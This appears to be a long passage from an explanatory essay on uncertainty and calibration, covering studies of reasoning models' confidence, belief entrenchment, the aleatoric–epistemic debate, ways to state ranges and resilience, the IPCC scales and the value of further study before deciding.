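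Other experiments found that reasoning improved calibration. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. Among other measures, they used expected calibration error, which is the gap between average stated confidence and the share of correct answers within groups of answers given with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an error of 4.2 points, against 12.9 for the standard version, though their accuracy was nearly the same (73 and 72%).

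The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical, so one set may be a copying error, but the other four models show the same pattern.

Yoon and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning mattered. They removed the passages where the Qwen model considered alternatives or backtracked, and kept only the steps that led to its final answer. Accuracy stayed at 73%, but the calibration error rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points. Adding the word "Wait" to the end of models' reasoning to make them continue did not reliably help.

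These findings are consistent if some reasoning is better than none, but more helps only when it turns up something relevant to the answer. Mei and colleagues found this pattern when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three depths of reasoning. On difficult science questions, going from the lowest to the highest depth raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. For questions that o3-mini got wrong at every depth, its calibration error rose by 7 points, which means it became more confident in its mistakes. Claude's calibration error rose by 2 points.

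*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on tasks with several valid solutions, models were better calibrated with long reasoning than with short reasoning. This makes sense, because a model that reasons longer is more likely to find solutions it had missed.

Asking a model to criticize its reasoning may improve calibration more than asking it to reason further. Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of that model and told it to find flaws, much as the students in Basel had to look for reasons their dates were wrong. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test in a current model than for predicting how it will perform.

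### Whether a model's first answer predicts how it will change

If a model became more confident during reasoning because it had found good arguments, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from its first answer alone. That follows from the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They had another model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. Then they fitted a line to the results:

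change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The Martingale Score is β₁. A score of zero means the earlier belief does not help predict the change. With a score of 0.1, if one claim starts 20 points higher than another, its change at the next step will be 2 points higher on average. High beliefs therefore tend to rise relative to low ones, whatever the question, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

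The tests covered six models, three sets of instructions and three kinds of question. When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept a scientific paper, and 0.103 for opinions that people had posted online for others to challenge. Each score is for one step, so if 0.037 applied to each of ten steps, two forecasts that started 10 points apart would end up about 14 points apart on average.

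Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. Telling them to stick to their first view raised it to 0.082. Having two copies of a model debate opposite sides helped more with forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. But debate raised the score in 13 of 18 cases when the question was whether to accept a paper.

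A positive score could also arise because a model's opening words give a cautious estimate based on part of the evidence, like the historian's 67% after one chronicle, and later steps rightly move it further from 50%. In that case, higher scores should go with more accurate forecasts. But He and colleagues found that, across their set-ups, forecasts with scores further from zero were less accurate. They did not find the same link for decisions about papers, possibly because acceptance depends on noisy human judgments.

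A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is coherent either. If its belief rose by five points at every step regardless of where it started, β₁ would be zero even though the change was predictable. A user can check for that by also looking at the average change.

### AI forecasters

The same experiment shows how hard forecasting was for these models without access to news. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket, and were about events after the models' training ended. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25.

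The six models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and forecasters can hardly predict current events well without reading about them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a newer system with web search would be, but it shows that thinking alone gave these models almost no useful information about what would happen.

Anyone who runs an AI forecaster every day can also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares the squared movement of a forecast with the fall in uncertainty. They first need to measure how much the forecast varies when there is no news. If runs on the same day have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the expected squared difference between one day's run and the next is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 from randomness alone. Over 50 days that adds up to 0.25, which is all the movement that evidence could justify for a forecast starting at 50%. Averaging 25 runs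 a day reduces the total from randomness to 0.01, which makes it possible to see how the forecast responds to news.

### Why researchers dispute the two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers who want to know whether more information would help often try to split a model's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A common method trains several models and uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits:

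entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the separate forecasts + disagreement

Engineers call the first term on the right aleatoric and the second epistemic. For Ruth's urn, the epistemic term is 0.53 bits, which comes from the difference between the two possible urns and equals the information she expected to gain by learning the contents. The other 0.47 bits are aleatoric.

A chatbot is normally a single trained model, so it has no other models to disagree with. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the formula then sets the epistemic part to zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Someone who trusted that label would wrongly conclude that looking up the fact wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

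Giving a single model several versions of a question can produce disagreement among its answers, but researchers label that disagreement differently. *Mapping from Meaning* calls variation between paraphrases epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that applies the same formula to different interpretations of a question and calls the disagreement aleatoric. The labels differ because paraphrases mean the same thing, so a model that answers them differently has a fault, whereas different interpretations may have different correct answers. But a program that rewrites questions can produce either paraphrases or new interpretations without anyone noticing.

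Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give an example that amounts to a coin with either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is as high as it can be, because one coin would always land heads and the other always tails. If it means how many possibilities remain, it is close to zero, because only two are left out of all the biases a coin could have. Other researchers define it as how far a question is from the examples in a model's training data, so they would need to see that data to measure it.

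The aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also nearly the same in practice. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two across twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both put every case in the same order. The supposedly aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which should be an epistemic task. The two quantities may really be separate and the estimates crude, but an engineer who has only the estimates would still learn little from the second one.

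Separating uncertainty that more evidence would narrow (epistemic) from uncertainty that it would not (aleatoric) may work better with the right data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studied models that first predict features people can recognise and then use them to reach an answer. The models' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.79 with how much human labellers disagreed, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. But the estimates tracked human disagreement only where the data included several people's labels, which chatbot questions rarely have.

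### Asking, searching or thinking

Kirchhof and colleagues propose asking what information is missing and whether interaction with the user could supply it. A user may not have made clear what she wants done, or may have left out a fact. For example, the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches. Training a model on more data can't remove this uncertainty, because only the user can say which country she means.

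Ambiguity can produce an ordinary-looking probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that "approve the bridge" means approving the money and 30% that it means approving the route. It also gives a 95% chance that the council approved the money and a 5% chance that it approved the route. Its overall probability of "yes" is then

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%

The model's probability would be 95% under one reading of the question and 5% under the other, so asking the user which she meant would move the figure to one of these without any search.

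In a conversation, the same uncertainty can be reducible while the model can still ask a question or look something up, and irreducible once the model has to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the traditional terms are still useful in training, for example when choosing which new data to collect. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the output.

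Some systems use stated confidence to decide whether to search. *SMARTCAL* (2024) describes one that labels steps in its reasoning as needing a search or relying on internal knowledge, and states its confidence in each label. A second model then corrects that confidence using a table based on earlier results. This should reduce needless searches and overconfident guesses. But low confidence alone doesn't show that a search will help. The system also needs to recognise whether the cause is an unfinished calculation, a missing fact or an unclear request.

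The choice becomes harder when a model carries out a long task by itself. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out that most research still concerns single questions and answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each right. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 60% chance of getting the whole task right. If the only possible error is a misunderstanding that would ruin every step, the chance is 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that confidence figures for separate steps can't capture such connections. In the second case, asking the user one question at the start might remove nearly all the risk, while checking the steps for separate mistakes would achieve little.

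### What a user may infer from "60 to 80%"

From a single reply of "60–80%", a user can infer little more than that the model's output leans towards "yes". The reply doesn't establish that 70% is the model's best estimate, that the range would be the same if she asked again, or that the range came from an analysis of what could move the figure to 60% or 80%. If the reply doesn't define the ends of the range, they may have no definite meaning.

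A record of past replies is more useful. Suppose an organisation has collected 200 claims to which the same model gave "60 to 80%", and 110 of them turned out to be true. The next similar claim given that range should get about 55%. The organisation can use the record to correct the estimate, but not to tell how much new evidence would change it. To learn that, it would have to give the model new evidence and see how much the answers changed.

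The user can also ask the model why it gave a range and what would narrow it. The reply may point to a missing document or an ambiguity she hadn't noticed. She should treat it as a suggestion to check, because the model may give reasons that are common in similar texts but unrelated to how it produced the numbers. If it names last week's vote as the main unknown, she can give it the minutes of the meeting. If the minutes plainly record the result and the range stays at "60 to 80%", the model either was wrong about what would narrow it or failed to use the evidence, and she should rely on the minutes.

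## How to state a range and how to act on it

A forecaster can spare her readers guesswork by saying how far she expects her estimate to move and what would move it. Gregory Lewis proposes a format for this in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. In his example, someone makes a quick guess that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. She may want to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" so that nobody thinks her guess is accurate to the percentage point. Lewis thinks she should keep the 12% and say separately how unsure she is of it. She might add that another five hours' work would probably move her estimate by 6 points. Or she could compare herself with a better estimator and say she is 95% sure that the median superforecaster would answer between 0 and 45%.

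"Five hours' work" could mean reading new reports or thinking about the ones the forecaster already has, but she can easily estimate the effect of each separately. If she says that five hours' thought would typically move her estimate by 2 points and the next crop survey by 6, a relief agency would probably learn more by waiting for the survey than by asking her to think again. The comparison with superforecasters is less useful for deciding what would help, because they might know things she doesn't or reason better from the same facts.

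She can also test her statements of resilience. If she says "6 points" for fifty forecasts and then does the extra work on all of them, they should typically change by about 6 points. Lewis accepts that this much detail is often a waste of time. For example, someone going into town can say she'll be back in a quarter of an hour or so.

### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote it meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this story and measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when made vaguer.

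They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal parts and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its part. Two parts correspond roughly to saying only whether something is likely, three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases such as "very unlikely". The table shows how much this rounding raised the Brier score, a measure of error, on average.

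| Forecasters | Seven parts | Three parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small before rounding. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to the nearer of two midpoints changes her 2% to 25% and raises the error to 0.0625.

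This is good evidence against replacing numbers with two or three categories, but weaker evidence for saying 12% instead of 10%. About three-quarters of the volunteers' forecasts were multiples of 5%, and even superforecasters could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability on average. Lewis acknowledges that rounding ordinary forecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% causes no significant loss of accuracy. He argues that the loss is real but too small to detect, since rounding discards information and should not improve a forecast.

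However, rounding can help overconfident forecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts to seven levels, the median error across all forecasters fell by 0.5%, although the mean rose. The forecasts concerned events an average of 76 days away, so the results provide little evidence about how finely anyone can judge a risk over the rest of the century.

Lewis's argument for keeping the 12% is stronger when someone will use the figure in a further calculation. If an aid agency multiplies the chance of famine by the number of lives it could save, rounding 12% down to 10% makes the answer a sixth too low. The agency can round at the end instead.

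The usual objection to exact numbers is that they mislead people. The US National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the government, said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they would imply "more rigor than we intend". A reader of Lewis's essay worried that a stranger in a pub who heard "12.4%" would assume the speaker was an expert on Sudan.

Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* reviews studies that partly answer this. Audiences initially found speakers equally credible whether the speakers used words, ranges or exact figures, and people tend to prefer exact figures when a decision matters. But neither finding shows that people understand how easily a figure could change. A speaker can tell them directly by stating the figure's resilience, and one who fears that "6 points" also sounds too exact can say "several points".

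A range can confuse decision-makers. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from 30 or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was there, and he complained that the discussion had left him more confused. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) recommends giving a president one probability and one statement of its "responsiveness", meaning how far new information might shift it. He can use the probability to help choose between the options he has today and the responsiveness to help decide whether to wait.

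Their later paper, *Analytic Confidence* (2017), separates responsiveness from two other things analysts mean by "confidence": the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The three can vary independently. An informant's report may be reliable, and every analyst may interpret it the same way, but a satellite photograph due tomorrow could still overturn their estimate. If an analyst reports only "high confidence", readers won't know that the photograph is a strong reason to wait a day before acting.

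### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a different format. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single number describes a risk poorly when people know little about the facts that determine it.

He explains the alternative with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. Your "Belief" that the next roll will show a star is the share of sides you know have one, which is 1/6. The "Plausibility" of a star is the share that remains after you remove the sides you know are blank, which is 4/6. The gap between the two figures, 3/6, is your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen.

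One can write this as three numbers that add up to 1:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]

Belief is the certainty for a claim, and Plausibility is Belief plus the remaining uncertainty. To get a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for the claim by the sum of the certainties for and against it. For the die, this gives 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen.

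Very different triplets can give the same probability. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the typical concerned participant began by putting the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Lohn shows that this could stand for either of these opinions:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

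Someone with the first triplet thinks she knows everything relevant and that catastrophe is as likely as drawing an ace from a pile of 16 cards that includes all four. Someone with the second has almost no evidence, but what she has is three to one against catastrophe. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask not only for the probability of an event but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

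A Bayesian would object that the second person's 25% leaves out 99.6% of her triplet. Using Lohn's formula amounts to assuming that the unseen sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the seen ones. If you instead treat each unseen side as equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability of rolling a star is 5/12, or 42%. Splitting the second person's ignorance evenly raises her probability from 25% to 50%. The formula also gives odd results when there is no evidence against a claim, such as turning [0.25, 0, 0.75] into a probability of 100% even though three-quarters of the triplet is ignorance.

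The Bayesian can also express ignorance without a triplet, by saying "42%, but seeing the other three sides would take me to somewhere between 17 and 67%". The ends of that range are the Belief and the Plausibility, and seeing the other sides would narrow it. A defender of Lohn's approach could reply that the 42% depends on an assumption about the unseen sides that the evidence doesn't support. This is the same dispute as whether evidence always supports a single credence. Lohn notes that even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic, thinks Belief and Plausibility suit the way people summarise what they have observed.

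The triplets are harder to use when an analyst combines several opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives 4%. Another, Yager's rule, counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that having several rules with sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. The example still shows why an analyst should ask what an expert means by "15% certain" before combining it with another expert's answer.

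You also can't tell from the triplet how to reduce the ignorance. Three different versions of the die could all have the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In the first, stickers cover the three unknown sides, so you would need to peel them off. In the second, each unknown side has a long multiplication printed on it and counts as a star if the answer is even, so you would need to work out the answers. In the third, each unknown side has a six-pointed squiggle, and nobody has said whether a squiggle counts as a star, so you would need to ask the person running the game. An expert who reports an ignorance of 0.5 should say which of these situations hers resembles.

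### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC asks its authors to separate the probability of a finding from the quality of the support for it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define a likelihood scale on which "likely" means 66 to 100%, "very likely" 90 to 100%, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%. They tell authors not to use the last phrase to express a lack of knowledge, and they prefer a numerical range, such as 90 to 95%, if there is enough information.

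Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use their judgment to combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers should not treat confidence as a probability. Authors usually give either a confidence level or a likelihood, and should state a likelihood only if their confidence is at least high. "Likely" on its own therefore implies that the evidence is fairly good.

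The ratings of evidence and agreement can help a reader judge what would narrow a range. Limited evidence with high agreement suggests collecting more data, while robust evidence with low agreement suggests that the experts should work out why they interpret the same data differently. Either kind of finding might receive "medium confidence", so a reader who sees only that label can't tell them apart. The separate ratings are still only a rough guide, since experts may agree because they share a mistake, or disagree because they are using different definitions.

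The guidance also calls for a "traceable account" of how authors reached each rating, and readers can look there for what might change it. But according to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a repeatable process. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that authors have used the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. In research that Dhami and Mandel cite, only 28% of people's interpretations of the IPCC's likelihood terms matched the official ranges, and printing the numbers beside the terms raised this to 54%.

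The table shows how a hydrologist might use each format to report the chance that a reservoir will run dry this summer.

| Format | Example | What it says about narrowing the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 to 40% | Nothing |
| Likelihood term | Unlikely | Nothing |
| Triplet | [0.1, 0.4, 0.5] | Much is unknown, but not how to find it out |
| Confidence with its two ratings | Medium confidence (limited evidence, high agreement) | More data would probably help |
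| Estimate with resilience | 20%. April's rainfall would typically move this by 10 points, and a day spent checking the model by 3 | What would help, and by how much |

The last format works only if the hydrologist has a credence to report. If she thinks the evidence permits anything from 10 to 40%, she should say so and explain why she can't choose.

### When to study before acting

Ruth, Nadia and Ingrid all said "50%, range 10 to 90%". Suppose each can pay £60 for something worth £100 if her claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ruth can buy a ticket that pays out if the next ball is red, and Nadia can buy one that pays out if her digit is even. Ingrid can buy equipment that kills crabs more quickly, which is worth £100 to her only if crabs feel pain.

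At 50%, buying now loses £10 on average, because the expected payment is £50. It becomes worthwhile only above 60%. But Ruth can first read the label on her urn, which will move her credence to 10% or 90% with equal chance. At 10% she will refuse and lose nothing, and at 90% she will buy and gain £30 on average. Before she reads the label, her expected gain is therefore

0.5 × £0 + 0.5 × (£90 − £60) = £15

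Without the label, her best choice is to refuse, which is worth £0, so reading the label is worth £15 before she subtracts what it costs. The calculation is the same for Nadia, whose evening of arithmetic will also move her probability to 10% or 90%, because it doesn't depend on whether the study is an experiment or an argument. If Nadia values her evening at more than £15, she should refuse the ticket without working out the digit.

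The value of studying depends on the price as well as the range.

| Price | Average gain from the better choice now | Average gain after studying | Value of studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £45 (buy) | £45 | £0 |
| £30 | £20 (buy) | £30 | £10 |
| £50 | £0 (either) | £20 | £20 |
| £60 | £0 (refuse) | £15 | £15 |
| £95 | £0 (refuse) | £0 | £0 |

Ruth would buy at £5 even if the probability were 10%, and she would refuse at £95 even if it were 90%. Learning what is in the urn would reduce her uncertainty just as much at these prices, but it could not change her decision.

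A study's value also depends on how likely each point in the range is. If Ruth thought every credence between 10 and 90% equally likely after the study, the study would be worth only £5.63 at a price of £60. A weaker study can be nearly as useful as a thorough one. Drawing one ball and putting it back would take her to 18% or 82%, which is worth £11. A second draw would add only about 90p, but a third would add almost £2 more, because it breaks the tie when the first two disagree. If each draw costs £1, planning to draw three balls is better than stopping after one.

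Waiting can make studying less valuable. Suppose the label takes a month to arrive, and by then the prize has fallen from £100 to £85. At 90% Ruth would then gain £16.50 instead of £30, so studying is worth £8.25. If the prize falls below about £67, she would refuse even at 90%, and waiting has no value. A person who already has a good reason to act can lose more by waiting. At a price of £30, Ruth gains £20 on average by buying now and £30 by studying first. If there is more than a one in three chance that someone withdraws the offer while she studies, she should buy now.

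Ingrid can't do the same calculation. At 10% the equipment loses £50 on average, and at 90% it gains £30, but her evidence doesn't single out a probability between them. An argument that settled which test for pain is right might move her probability to 10% or 90%, but she has no basis for saying how likely each result is. She can still work out that the argument is worth at most £18.75, which is its value if the chance of reaching 90% is 62.5%. If that chance is 50%, the argument is worth £15, as it is for Nadia, and if she is sure of the result, it is worth nothing. So an argument that costs £20 to find isn't worth it on any of the probabilities she permits.

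Ingrid needs a further rule to decide whether to buy, and different rules can give different answers. Suppose the price drops to £45. If she uses the midpoint of her range, she should buy, because her average gain is £5. If she uses only the worst probability in the range, 10%, she should refuse, because she would lose £35 on average. Levi's rule allows either choice, because each is best on some permissible probability. She can't settle which rule to adopt by gathering more evidence about crabs, so she has to decide how cautious to be.

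### Choosing what to work on

Suppose a town's engineer says there is a 5 to 40% chance of "a serious flood" in the next ten years, and the council should build a barrier if the chance is above 20%. The council should first ask what she means by "serious". She may think there is a 40% chance that water enters at least one house and a 5% chance that it enters at least a hundred. If the barrier is worth its cost only in the larger kind of flood, the relevant chance is 5%, so the council can decide against building it without any research. Defining the event usually comes first because it takes little time, and because people need the definition to know which data to collect and which calculations to check.

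If she meant the larger kind, the council can ask where the 5% and the 40% come from. She may have used two formulas for the river's flow without working out which suits a valley this steep, in which case the council should pay for a few days of her time. If instead she has only six years of river levels, older records or a new gauge upstream would help more. A gauge takes years to produce useful data, so if the decision can wait that long, the council should install it early and have her check the formulas in the meantime.

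If the barrier were worth building at any chance above 3%, the council should build it now, because the whole range is above that threshold and a better estimate would only delay the work. If the range still includes the threshold after she has done everything affordable, the council still has to decide. It can use her credence if she has one, and otherwise needs a further rule, as Ingrid does. It might also build a smaller barrier that it can raise later, if building in stages adds little to the cost.

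When a decision depends on dozens of estimates, it is rarely possible to study them all. Heckerman and Jimison propose asking, for each uncertain estimate, how much it might change with further work and what that work would cost. A computer can then calculate which estimates are worth refining. Heckerman and Jimison argue that ranges alone are not enough for this calculation. If one event has a probability of 40 to 60%, and a second has a probability of 30 to 80% if the first happens, the probability of both is 12 to 48%. That range doesn't show how likely each value within it is, so it can't show whether narrowing it would be worth the money.

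The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to a program's own calculations around 1990. A game-playing program could always search further before it moves, but the clock is running. They treated each calculation as an action with a value:

net value of a computation = expected value of the choice made after it − expected value of the current best choice − cost of the time

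A game-playing program should stop searching when more search is very unlikely to change its move, even if it would improve the program's estimate of who is winning. A person can apply the same test to her own thinking. Someone whose credence is 20%, and who would act only above 60%, should not spend another hour on a question if she expects that hour to change her credence by about 3 percentage points.

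Someone who judges each step separately can stop too soon. The careful multiplier could tell in advance that using only two digits of each number would leave her at about 50%, so that step looked worthless by itself. But four digits were enough to settle her question. She should compare whole plans, such as "work with four digits, then decide", as well as single steps.

Deciding whether to think further also takes time. Heckerman and Jimison expect their method to help with large models, where nobody can see at a glance which estimate matters most. They say intuition will usually do for a decision as simple as a football bet, so Nadia can decide quickly whether an evening of arithmetic is worth £15.
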